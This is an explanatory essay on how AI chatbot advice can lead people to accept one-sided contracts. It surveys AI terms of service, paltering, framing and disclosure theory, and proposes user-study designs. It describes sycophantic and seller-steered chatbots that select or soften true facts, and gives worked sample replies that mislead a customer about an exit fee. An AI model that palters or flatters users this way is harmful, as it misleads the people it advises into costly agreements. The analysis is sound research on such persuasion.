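# How conversational AI advice affects whether people accept unfavourable agreements

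## One-sided agreements and the assistants people consult about them

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether to sign leases, loans and phone plans, and companies put their own chatbots on the pages where customers are about to agree to terms. Advice from these chatbots can change whether a person accepts an unfavourable agreement, meaning one that leaves them worse off than an available alternative, including not signing. No experiment appears to have tested this effect directly on contract terms, so the evidence comes from related settings such as investment funds, online purchases and personal advice, and from legal research on how people treat contracts they have not read.

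### Contracts that almost nobody reads

A standard-form contract is a set of terms that one party writes in advance and offers to every customer on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Customers choose based on the price and a few main features, and accept the remaining terms as part of the deal. Banks, car rental companies, insurers and nearly all online services use these contracts.

Very few customers look at those remaining terms. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, cite a 2014 study by Yannis Bakos and colleagues in which 0.2% of a large sample of internet users clicked through to the linked terms, and a click doesn't show that the person read anything. Not reading is fairly sensible. Wilkinson-Ryan, in *The Psychology of Misleadingness*, a 2025 essay on deception in contracts, quotes the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar's explanation that most clauses cover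 unlikely events, so the effort of working out what they mean, let alone improving them, is likely to outweigh the benefit. That is true of each contract on its own, but a company that knows its customers don't read has little to lose by putting a harsh clause deep in the text.

Courts treat the customer as having agreed anyway. In US law, a person assents to a standard form by an outward act, such as signing it or clicking "I agree", after a fair chance to see the terms, even if they don't know what the terms are. Newman and Sawicki cite a 2006 survey by Mark Lemley, which found that every court to consider the "I agree" type of contract had enforced it. When customers contest their assent, judges look at the design of the page, such as whether the link to the terms was underlined. Wilkinson-Ryan thinks such questions are largely beside the point, because everybody already knows that further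 terms exist, and a more visible link doesn't tell people what those terms contain.

A misled customer has some narrow legal remedies. A court can undo a contract for misrepresentation, but only if the customer was justified in relying on the false statement, and a disclaimer in the fine print weakens that claim. Courts reserve the doctrine of unconscionability for extreme cases. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Consumer Contracts (2024), a summary of case law that courts may follow, goes further. Under section 7, a term is unenforceable if the business obtained it by deception, which includes using standard terms to contradict a material promise made before the customer agreed.

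Ordinary people seem to be stricter with the customer than section 7 would be. In an earlier study that Wilkinson-Ryan describes, participants read about a woman who signed up for a phone data plan at a promotional rate. A clause deep in the contract moved her to "standard pricing", almost 50% higher, after any late payment. She had neither read the clause nor expected it, and nobody had warned her. Even so, 74% of participants judged that she had consented to it, and 17% that she had not. In another study, participants thought an unfair term equally fair and enforceable whether the customer saw it in a short contract at the rental counter or got it in a packet of papers after signing. People who judge others this way may well judge themselves the same way and not complain, so what happens just before they accept matters a good deal.

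Language models initially seemed like a remedy for one-sided agreements. In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, published in The Regulatory Review, Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher proposed that software read, explain and score contracts for consumers, but warned that firms might learn to manipulate it.

### What one-sided terms look like

A one-sided term gives the drafter rights or protections at the other party's expense and offers that party little in return. The terms of AI services are good examples because people who ask a chatbot about a contract have usually already accepted such terms.

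Newman and Sawicki collected the terms of 86 generative AI products between January and May 2025. They chose the products from a list of the most visited and a law firm's list of those its clients wanted to track. At least two research assistants coded each set of terms, and Newman and Sawicki resolved the differences. The shares below come from their tables, and the indemnity figure is 75 of the 86 products.

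| Clause | Share of products | What it means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| No warranty | 97.7% | The provider excludes or limits its promises about quality |
| Change of terms without the other side's consent | 96.5% | The provider can rewrite the agreement later |
| Exclusion of categories of damages | 96.5% | The user cannot recover, for example, indirect losses |
| Indemnity by the user | 87.2% | The user covers certain claims and costs that the provider faces |
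| Waiver of negligence claims | 84.9% | The user gives up claims over the provider's carelessness |
| Cap on damages | 83.7% | The user can recover only up to a limit, often a small one |
| Arbitration | 54.7% | A private arbitrator decides most disputes instead of a court |
| Class-action waiver | 51.2% | Users cannot sue as a group |

Yodayo reserves the right "at Our sole discretion, to modify or replace these Terms at any time", and InVideo caps damages at $50. More than half of the products (47) have terms that one party can change without meaningful notice. Only two providers promise to protect the user, in certain circumstances, if someone claims that the system's output infringes a copyright. The AI companies include arbitration and class-action clauses less often than other online businesses, where an earlier survey found them in 66% and 65% of terms respectively.

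The terms of the two best-known American developers differ in ways users are unlikely to guess. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, provide the service "as is". Disputes go to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account, and the user gives up class actions and jury trials. Only businesses have to indemnify OpenAI. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individuals also have to indemnify the company for claims arising from, among other things, their use of the service, but there is no arbitration clause, and disputes go to the courts in San Francisco. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user, whereas Anthropic may revise its terms at its discretion, and users accept the changes if they keep using the service after the company posts or otherwise announces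 them.

Both companies also limit what they owe for bad advice. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is the same except that it counts only six months of fees. Where local law allows such caps, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. If a chatbot's advice led that person into a lease that cost them $5,000, they would bear nearly all of the loss. ChatGPT users also agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and Claude users agree not to rely on it for advice about financial products.

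European consumers get similar terms on quality and liability. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined six services as offered to EU consumers in November 2025, with two annotators answering 59 questions about each. None of the six providers assured quality. All six could change the service without notice, and all made users liable for outputs as well as inputs, although users have no control over how the model works. Consumers did better on applicable law, since every provider except DeepSeek acknowledged their local law. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers with academic users in mind and found that the strictness of the terms also varies by provider.

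None of these counts measures harm. Courts might refuse to enforce some of the clauses, and Wilkinson-Ryan explains why companies include doubtful ones anyway: if the worst outcome is that a court strikes out a single term, the company risks very little by including it, and some customers will obey it. An agreement full of one-sided terms can also be a good one for the person who accepts it. Since 84 of the 86 products exclude or limit warranties, avoiding those terms mostly means going without the tool, and someone who gets useful work out of a free chatbot is probably better off accepting them. But nearly half of the products have no arbitration clause, so a user who cares about access to the courts could pick one of those.

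### How many people ask

The best recent figures concern legal problems in the UK. JUSTICE, a law charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years (*One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, 2026). Of those with a dispute, 233 (about 16%) had discussed it with a chatbot. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. Consumer, housing and employment disputes were particularly common topics.

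JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of people recruited through Prolific, an online panel, between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers set quotas to match the national population on characteristics such as age and gender, but people who answer online surveys for money may be more willing than average to try a chatbot. The respondents also already had a dispute, so the survey doesn't show how many people consult a chatbot before they sign anything.

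Good figures for financial and purchasing advice are harder to find. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 13% use chatbots to get news and one in ten for emotional support. This gives some idea of how far Americans trust chatbots with personal matters, but little information about contracts.

### Three positions an assistant can occupy

In the simplest arrangement, the user picks the adviser, as when a tenant pastes a lease into Claude and asks whether to sign it. Anthropic has no stake in the lease, but it also owes the tenant much less than a solicitor would. The Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulation in England and Wales, warned in its 2026 statement *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that people who use an AI legal tool directly may have none of the protections that come with a regulated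 lawyer. Loyal Agents, a project that catalogues the terms of AI services, found no clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that expressly denies a fiduciary duty (a duty to put the client's interests first), but it classed the terms as implicitly shifting risk to the user through the clauses on reliance and liability.

Sometimes the other party to the contract supplies the chatbot, as when a phone company puts a sales assistant on its checkout page. Because the company writes the instructions, the chatbot can be a steered assistant, which is one that someone other than the user has told to promote a particular choice. Its promises may also be unenforceable. Newman and Sawicki found a merger clause, which cancels promises made outside the written contract, in 67.4% of the AI terms they studied, and US courts generally enforce such clauses. If a seller's contract contains one, a customer who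 signs because the chatbot promised easy cancellation may not be able to hold the seller to that promise, unless a court follows a rule like section 7 of the Restatement.

In the third position, which is harder for users to see, a general assistant can look like an independent adviser while its maker earns money from sellers. OpenAI now sells advertising campaigns to businesses under its *Advertising Terms* (2026). Advertising contracts don't show that payment alters any answer, but they do give the maker a financial interest in what users buy. The maker would normally have no such interest in a tenant's question about a lease.

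The same model can serve in all three positions because OpenAI also sells access to its models to businesses that build their own services. A user who has learned to trust ChatGPT's advice on a lease may extend that trust to a shop's chatbot that uses the same model but follows the shop's instructions. An agent that signs on the user's behalf is different because the user then makes no decision that advice could influence.

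### Words for what advice does

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or support the user beyond what the facts warrant. If the customer offered the phone plan in Wilkinson-Ryan's study told an assistant that it looked like a bargain, a sycophantic reply would be to congratulate her on finding it. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports the JUSTICE researchers' concern that a friendly, validating tone can reinforce false beliefs.

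Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that changes how people weigh them. "You keep the low rate as long as you pay on time" and "one late payment raises your bill by almost half" describe the same clause. An assistant could also mention the low rate and leave out the clause, which could mislead people even though everything it said was true.

Deference means following an adviser or a document because it seems authoritative, without checking the reasons. The customer defers to the assistant if she signs because it sounded like a lawyer, and to the contract if she pays the higher rate without protest because the document seems to have legal force.

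A company or a regulator can add disclosure and friction. Disclosure is telling the user about a term, such as the late-payment clause, or about the adviser's interest in the user's choice, such as the phone company's payments to the assistant's maker. Friction is a delay or an extra step between the advice and the acceptance, such as a day's wait before the "I agree" button works.

### Understanding, accepting and ending up worse off

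Advice can affect whether a person understands the terms, whether she accepts them, and whether she ends up better or worse off. Research that measures only one of these can easily mislead readers about the other two.

In an example with invented prices, the phone plan costs $40 a month at the promotional rate and $60 at the standard rate over a 24-month contract, while a rival charges a flat $45 with no late-payment clause. A customer who always pays on time spends $960 on the promotional plan against $1,080 with the rival, so she gains $120 by accepting. A customer who pays late in the third month, and is charged the standard rate from the fourth, spends $1,380 and loses $300. Both accepted the clause and may have understood it perfectly, but they differed in how likely they were to miss a payment. An assistant that explained the clause well but never asked about that likelihood would have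 improved their understanding without helping either of them choose.

The acceptance rate, the share of people who agree to the terms they see, is an equally poor guide on its own. An assistant could lower it by making everyone suspicious of every agreement. That would leave the second customer $300 better off with the rival and the first $120 worse off. Better discrimination would help both customers. Discrimination is how well a person's decisions separate good agreements from bad ones, and it can improve while the acceptance rate stays the same.

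## How true statements can lead someone to accept a bad deal

An assistant can lead a customer into an unfavourable agreement through selective truth, which means making only true statements but choosing them to give a misleading overall impression. Much of the theory about this predates chatbots and concerns salespeople and negotiators.

### Two phone contracts

In an invented example, a customer is choosing between two phone contracts. Contract F costs $30 a month for 24 months, with a $400 fee for leaving early. Contract G costs $35 a month, and she can cancel at any time. She thinks there is a 40% chance that she will move abroad after month 6 and stop needing the phone. Otherwise, she will stay for the full two years.

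| | F | G | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays 24 months | $720 | $840 | F costs $120 less |
| She leaves after month 6 | $580 | $210 | F costs $370 more |
| Average, with a 40% chance of leaving | $664 | $588 | F costs $76 more |

The average cost of F is 0.6 × $720 + 0.4 × $580, or $664. If p is the chance of leaving, F costs on average 370p − 120(1 − p) dollars more than G. This difference is zero when p is 120/490, or about 24.5%, and above that F is the worse choice for anyone who goes by average cost. A customer who stays saves $120 with F, so F is not a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another in every possible outcome. Judging whether she is making a mistake therefore requires knowing p as well as the terms of the two contracts.

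The statement "F saves you $5 every month you stay" is true whatever p is. It is true even for a customer who leaves after month 6, when she has saved $30 and owes $400.

Suppose she tells an assistant that she may move abroad and that F looks like the better deal. An agreeable assistant could congratulate her on saving $5 a month, or $120 over two years. If she had leaned towards G, it would have praised the freedom to cancel. An assistant steered by F's provider would promote F whichever way she leaned, and it might even mention the fee: "F saves you $5 every month you stay, and the exit fee applies only if you leave early." A balanced assistant could say that F saves her $120 if she stays for two years but costs $370 more if she leaves after six months, so F is cheaper on average only if her chance of leaving is below about 25%. All of these answers are true, but only the balanced one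 lets her see that G costs less on average when her chance of leaving is 40%.

### Paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied negotiators who palter. Paltering means actively using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from a lie of commission, which uses a false statement, and from a lie of omission, which means not correcting a listener's existing mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a car failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

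Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, works even on a person who asks the right question, whereas a lie of omission works only if the listener holds the mistaken belief and doesn't ask about it. This matters for contracts because asking questions is the obvious defence against fine print.

The best evidence that palters change what people accept comes from a face-to-face experiment with 80 students. Each student played a landowner negotiating with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial use. The buyer ran a residential firm but planned to build commercially, and the student had instructions to ask about the planned use. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

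Sellers who heard the truth would accept $53.64 million on average, compared with $46.46 million for those who heard the palter (a true but misleading statement) and $45.23 million for those who heard the lie. The difference between the palter and the lie could easily be due to chance. Only 8% of the sellers who heard the palter thought the buyer would build commercially, compared with 92% of those who heard the truth. Until the researchers revealed the buyer's plan, the sellers who heard the palter also trusted the buyer no less than the other sellers did.

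An evasive answer to a direct question did about as much damage as a lie, and the sellers didn't notice the evasion. But the groups were small, and little real money was at stake, since the lower price cost the average seller about $1.80 under the bonus rules. The sellers were also setting a price rather than accepting someone else's terms, and they were listening to a person. I expect the mechanism to carry over to a customer who asks a chatbot about exit fees, but the size of the effect might differ.

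People seem to find it easier to justify paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, than lying. In an online study, 550 participants played a car seller. Of those who could palter, 71% chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 55% of those who could lie, even though the lie gave them a better chance of selling. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% said they lied.

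Other researchers have accused one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record who collected the data for this paper, three of the four say she was not involved in collecting it for the land or car studies, and the fourth doesn't know. The same three say she was involved in the survey of executives, so the 52% figure deserves more caution than the rest.

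*Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering as a type of misleading output from language models, alongside others such as weasel words and unverified claims. Whether a language model can intend to mislead anyone is a difficult question, but a customer choosing between F and G ends up with the same wrong impression either way.

### The same facts in different words

An assistant can also state every relevant fact and still sway the decision through its wording. "F saves you $120 if you stay" and "G costs you $120 extra if you stay" describe the same difference, the first as a gain from choosing F and the second as a loss from choosing G. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so the second version probably pushes harder towards F. Describing F's exit fee as a loss makes F less appealing, because "You lose $400 if you leave" sounds worse than "there is nothing extra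 to pay if you see out the term".

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested which of these methods language models use. They wrote 160 scenarios in areas such as finance, health and law, each with three facts for a decision and three against it. Twelve model configurations each summarised the facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once as an employee of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal instruction didn't tell the model how to pursue the goal or ask it to mislead anyone.

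The models rarely dropped facts. Leaving out one of the three unfavourable facts would have moved the selection score by 0.33, but the average shift was never larger than about 0.03. The models changed the wording more. A judge rated each mention of a fact as favouring the goal (1), neutral (0) or working against it (−1). Describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", for example, would count as favouring the goal. The average rating rose by 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the model. Most models also moved favourable facts closer to the start.

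This looks a lot like the steered answer about F, which mentions the fee but makes it sound minor. Omission may be more common with real contracts, because a model summarising dozens of clauses has to leave most of them out, whereas these models had only six facts to include. Giannouris and colleagues measured the models' text, not its effect on readers, so the scores don't show how many people would have decided differently.

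### Why silence should give an adviser away

A classic argument in economics implies that leaving facts out shouldn't help a seller. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can report or conceal any of these facts but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law forbids it. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other and the buyer's guesses about the salesman's behaviour are correct, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

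Suppose exit fees of $0, $100, $200, $300 and $400 are equally common, and customers assume a provider that doesn't mention its fee charges the average, $200.

1. Providers that charge $0 or $100 would rather say so than have customers assume $200. They disclose.
2. The silent providers now charge $200, $300 or $400, so a sensible customer takes silence to mean $300. The $200 provider discloses.
3. Silence now means $350 on average, and the $300 provider discloses too.
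4. Only the $400 provider is left, and customers correctly read its silence as $400.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, a customer who heard about F's $5 saving but nothing about leaving early would assume the worst about leaving early.

Customers can be suspicious of an omission only if they notice it. Milgrom assumed that buyers can detect any concealment, and can even verify a claim like "I have reported everything I know", but he acknowledged that this assumption is extreme. A customer who has never come across an exit fee won't notice when an adviser fails to mention one. Almost nobody reads standard-form contracts, so most customers don't know which topics an honest adviser should cover.

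She also has to believe that the adviser knows the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests sometimes give no clear result. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so they think somewhat better of a bad product than they should. Customers often have the same problem with a general chatbot. If the customer pasted in only the page with the prices, she can't tell whether the chatbot didn't know about F's fee or knew about it and left it out.

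Many people don't draw the right conclusion from silence, even when they could. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran the disclosure game with real participants. Those with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Without repeated feedback, many of the other participants were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. Contracts give people very little such feedback. Someone who signs F learns what the silence meant only if she leaves early, and by then she may not remember what the assistant told her.

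Limited attention is also a problem, even for a perfectly rational buyer. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one she heard. She isn't fooled on average, but she can't distinguish between two contracts whose best k facts are the same, even if one has a terrible clause among the omitted facts. A chatbot that replies in two short paragraphs imposes this sort of limit. A user who treats those paragraphs as a fair sample of the contract is worse off still, because she doesn't assume that the omitted facts are less favourable.

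### Knowing about the bias

A customer who knows how the adviser works may still accept a bad deal. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied when one person can persuade another to change her action, and their framework shows why this can happen.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 contracts are good for the customer, and that she loses as much from a bad contract as she gains from a good one. She signs only if the chance that a contract is good is at least 50%, so without advice she never signs. The provider's assistant runs a "fairness check" that passes all 30 good contracts and 30 of the 70 bad ones, and it truthfully tells her whether each contract passed. She knows exactly how lenient the check is, so she knows that a contract that passes has a 50% chance of being good. She therefore signs all 60 contracts that pass, and 30 of them are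 unfavourable.

The acceptance rate has gone from 0 to 60%, although no statement was false and she made no mistake. On average she is no better or worse off, since the gains from the 30 good contracts cancel out the losses from the 30 bad ones. A stricter check that failed every bad contract would have given her the gains without the losses.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a "factual" sycophant, a chatbot that chooses its replies only to please the user. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two true facts and shows her only the one that better supports it.

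In the model's main settings, a fact points in the right direction 60% of the time. Applied to contracts, this means that each fact about a good contract has a 60% chance of being favourable, and each fact about a bad one has a 40% chance. An impartial chatbot, which picks facts at random, would therefore report a favourable fact about a bad contract 40% of the time. If the user says that the contract looks good, a sycophantic chatbot choosing between two facts reports a favourable one whenever at least one is favourable, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who started out 50% confident that the contract was good, and who thought the fact was picked at random, would become 60% confident after hearing a favourable one. If she knew that the chatbot picks favourable facts whenever it can, she should move only to about 57%. In the next round she is more likely to say that the contract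 looks good, so the chatbot is more likely to pick favourable facts again.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened more often with the factual sycophant, and most often with a sycophant that could also invent facts. Warning the user reduced the effect but did not remove it, partly because the user had to judge both the claim and the chatbot's sycophancy from the same replies. The users were mathematical models, and a real conversation about a phone contract would not last 100 rounds. For a short conversation about F, the single-round figures above are probably a better guide, and they imply a fairly small effect on the user's belief.

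*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result about examples. If a customer suspects that F is a good deal and the chatbot gives examples chosen to fit that idea, each one makes her more confident even though she learns nothing new about F. To learn more, she would have had to ask for examples of people who regretted choosing F.

### Persuasion and manipulation

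The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a steered chatbot and distinguishes two ways of changing someone's mind. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person able to think them over. In manipulation, the persuader deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

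Selective truth doesn't fall neatly on one side of that line:

- If the provider's chatbot says that it works for the provider, makes the best case for F and states the $400 fee plainly, that is rational persuasion, even though it is one-sided.
- If it hides both its instructions and the fee, that is manipulation. Its goal isn't open, and the customer can't think over a fee she doesn't know about.
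- The agreeable assistant is harder to place. It has no hidden goal and nobody set out to mislead her, so its answer fails the "deliberately" part of the definition. But she knows no more about the fee than the customer in the previous case.
- The steered answer that mentions the fee in soft words is a borderline case. She has enough information to ask how much the fee is, and whether the wording exploits a bias or is just ordinary selling is a matter of degree.

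For contracts, a more useful test may be whether the missing or softened fact would have changed the customer's decision. The exit fee changes it at p = 40% but not at p = 0. Akbulut and colleagues would still object to the manipulation at p = 0, because they count manipulation as a harm in itself ("process harm") whether or not it leads to a bad result ("outcome harm"). I think that is the right standard for how companies should build assistants, but it doesn't help to count unfavourable agreements, because a customer whom the chatbot manipulated into F still saves $120 if they stay for two years.

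The law can also apply to statements that are true but misleading. Section 7 of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, as Wilkinson-Ryan quotes it, covers a business that obscures a material term or its effect, including a charge the consumer has to pay, even if the business says nothing false. The section applies to acts by the business, so it could cover the business's own chatbot but probably not an independent assistant that was merely agreeable.

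As with the phone data plan, the public may be less willing to let customers out of a deal. Wilkinson-Ryan surveyed 1,501 Americans about misleading advertisements, including one for a "No Fee Checking Account" with "Minimum balance required" in small print. The customer in the story deposited $437 and paid a $9 monthly fee because his balance was below $500. About 77% of those who read this version called the advertisement misleading, but 59% also blamed the customer, 79% thought he had agreed to the fee, and only about a quarter thought he should have a legal right to cancel. "No fee" is closer to an outright falsehood than "F saves you $5 every month you stay", so people might have even less sympathy for a customer misled by purely true statements.

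### When the one-sided term is worth accepting

A one-sided term can be worth accepting. An exit fee protects the provider from customers who leave after a few months, so the provider can charge less. A customer with only a 10% chance of leaving pays $706 on average for F and $777 for G. If an assistant talks her out of F, she pays $71 more on average, nearly as much as the $76 that the first customer loses by accepting it.

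Warning every customer about exit fees can therefore cost them more than recommending F to everyone. Suppose that 70 of 100 customers have a 10% chance of leaving and the other 30 have a 40% chance. An assistant that sends everybody to F costs the 30 a total of $2,280 compared with their better option, while one that scares everybody away from exit fees costs the 70 a total of $4,970.

A sensible person might also care about the maximum cost, not just the average. In this example, the maximum is $720 under F and $840 under G. Someone on a tight budget could reasonably choose F with a 40% chance of leaving, as long as she knows about the fee. Ben-Shahar's point that most clauses cover remote events also supports the defence of one-sided terms, because a clause that will almost certainly never apply is worth giving up for even a small discount.

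The weak part of this defence is the assumption that customers get the discount. Customers can see that F charges less than G, but a provider that adds a clause nobody reads doesn't have to lower its price to attract them, and may keep the gain. An assistant could check by comparing similar contracts with and without the clause. For F and G it would find a discount of $5 a month, but it would still have to ask the customer how likely she is to leave.

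## How a user study can measure the harm

A customer who signs F after talking to a chatbot might have signed it anyway, because it looked cheap or she never worries about exit fees. To show that the advice affects acceptance, researchers have to offer similar people the same contracts and randomly assign them different advice. They also need a way to tell which acceptances were mistakes.

### Deciding which acceptances are mistakes

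Harm is easiest to measure when one option is dominated, meaning that it is worse than the alternative for everyone. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used two index funds, one of which always paid out more however the market moved, so choosing the other was a mistake whatever a person's attitude to risk. A contract study could use two $35-a-month phone plans that are identical except that one has a $400 exit fee. Most people would spot that at once, so researchers would have to spread the difference over several fees or bury it in pages of terms. The bigger problem is that harsh clauses often come with a lower price, and we would learn little about those contracts from a study of dominated ones.

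An expected-cost calculation, like the one for F and G, can handle such trade-offs. Researchers don't know a real customer's chance of leaving, but they can set one for participants by telling them that a random draw has a 40% chance of "moving them abroad" after month 6. Some participants may still prefer F for its lower maximum cost, and the benchmark would wrongly count their choice as a mistake. Random assignment spreads these people evenly across the groups, so the comparison between groups remains mostly valid, unless one assistant persuades people to choose F by pointing out its lower maximum cost.

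Expert ratings let researchers use real contracts. Several lawyers would rate each contract separately, and the researchers would report how often the lawyers agreed. But lawyers can judge whether a term is one-sided more easily than whether the whole agreement is unfavourable for a particular person. A warranty exclusion, for instance, is one-sided but often worth accepting. The lawyers would therefore need to see the person's circumstances and alternatives as well as the text.

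Researchers could also ask people months later whether they regret signing, but regret depends heavily on luck. Of 100 customers with a 10% chance of leaving, about 10 will pay F's exit fee and probably regret signing, even though it was a good decision on average. Of 100 with a 40% chance, about 60 will stay, save $120 and see no reason to regret signing.

How confident people feel right after deciding is also a poor measure of harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that talking to a chatbot made people more confident even in tasks that depended on personal preferences, where the study had no direct measure of decision quality.

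### Comparison groups

A full study would have five groups, and each comparison would answer a different question.

| Group | Compared with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | No help | The effect of knowing the main terms |
| Neutral assistant | Plain summary | The effect of a conversation beyond the information in it |
| Agreeable assistant | Neutral assistant | The effect of sycophancy |
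| Steered assistant | Neutral assistant | The effect of instructions to promote one contract |

The last two assistants still need to be compared with the no-help group, because an agreeable assistant could do worse than a neutral one and still leave people better off than if they had signed alone. A search-engine group is also useful, since many people would otherwise search the web. *The Double-Edged Mind* included such a group in an investment experiment that compared a chatbot with a search engine and with no extra source.

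The choice of control can change how large an effect appears. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues compared their steered chatbot with static cards that were also one-sided. This comparison measures how much a conversation adds to the effect of one-sided cards, rather than the harm compared with no advice. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, which the researchers suggest may partly explain why the chatbot looked weaker there.

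A neutral assistant is also hard to build, because ordinary chatbots already tend to take the user's side. Before the chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning, then checked the transcripts to see how far each version of the chatbot had favoured that side. A contract study could do the same, although telling a researcher "I'm leaning towards signing" might make a person more likely to sign. Without asking, researchers have to infer the assistant's influence from the no-help group, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) did where it had no record of people's initial decisions.

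People in the no-help group may also ask a chatbot for advice. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window, mainly to stop them looking up the study's invented charities, but anyone with a phone could still use a chatbot there.

### Real or hypothetical stakes

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), participants made a hypothetical purchase after talking to a shopping assistant. People who lose nothing by choosing badly may follow the assistant just to finish sooner, so the effect could be larger than in a real shop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), participants instead chose a book that they would receive. The choice was real, but a sponsored book isn't necessarily a worse one, so the experiment is better evidence of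 steering than of harm.

A contract study could have both real stakes and a benchmark if it scaled down F and G. Each participant would get $10 and pay a hundredth of the real prices, and a random draw would give them a 40% chance of leaving the contract early.

- With F, they keep $2.80 if they stay and $4.20 if they leave, or $3.36 on average.
- With G, they keep $1.60 if they stay and $7.90 if they leave, or $4.12 on average.

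Choosing F therefore costs 76 cents on average. The money is real, but it is probably too little to make anyone read ten pages of terms, and people might take more care over an actual $400 fee. But participants who know that researchers are watching may also read more than they would at home. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

### Checking that the assistants were equally accurate

If the steered assistant falsely tells customers that F's provider usually waives the exit fee, any extra acceptances may come from the lie. To test selective truth, researchers have to show that the assistant's statements were about equally accurate in every group. Akbulut and colleagues told one version of their chatbot not to invent misinformation or deceive participants, but such an instruction isn't enough because a model can break it.

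After the experiment, raters who don't know which group each transcript came from should compare the assistant's factual claims with the contract, and the researchers should report the share of false claims per group. A language model could do most of the rating if people checked a sample. The raters should also record which important terms the assistant left out and whether its wording favoured one contract, because an accuracy score doesn't measure either.

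If the steered assistant made more false claims, dropping the conversations that contain them won't fix the problem. Customers who ask a lot of questions give an assistant more chances to say something false, so the steered group would be left with less curious customers than the others. It is safer to have the assistant choose from a list of statements that a lawyer has already approved, although this makes the conversation less natural.

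### Why the acceptance rate isn't enough

Suppose a study shows people equal numbers of fair and unfair contracts, with these invented results:

| | Fair contracts accepted | Unfair contracts accepted | All contracts accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Assistant X | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.76 |
| Assistant Y | 85% | 25% | 55% | 1.71 |

Under Y, people accept more of the fair contracts and half as many of the unfair ones as they do with no help. This is a large improvement, but the overall acceptance rate is only five points lower because the two changes partly offset each other.

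The last column comes from signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Imagine that each contract gives the reader an impression of how good it is. Fair contracts give better impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, and the reader signs whenever the impression passes some threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of fair and unfair contracts, in standard deviations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

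d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here H is the share of fair contracts that people accept (hits), and FA is the share of unfair contracts that they accept (false alarms). The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.52.

1. With no help, d′ = 0.52 − 0 = 0.52.
2. With X, d′ = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76.
3. With Y, d′ = 1.04 − (−0.67) = 1.71.

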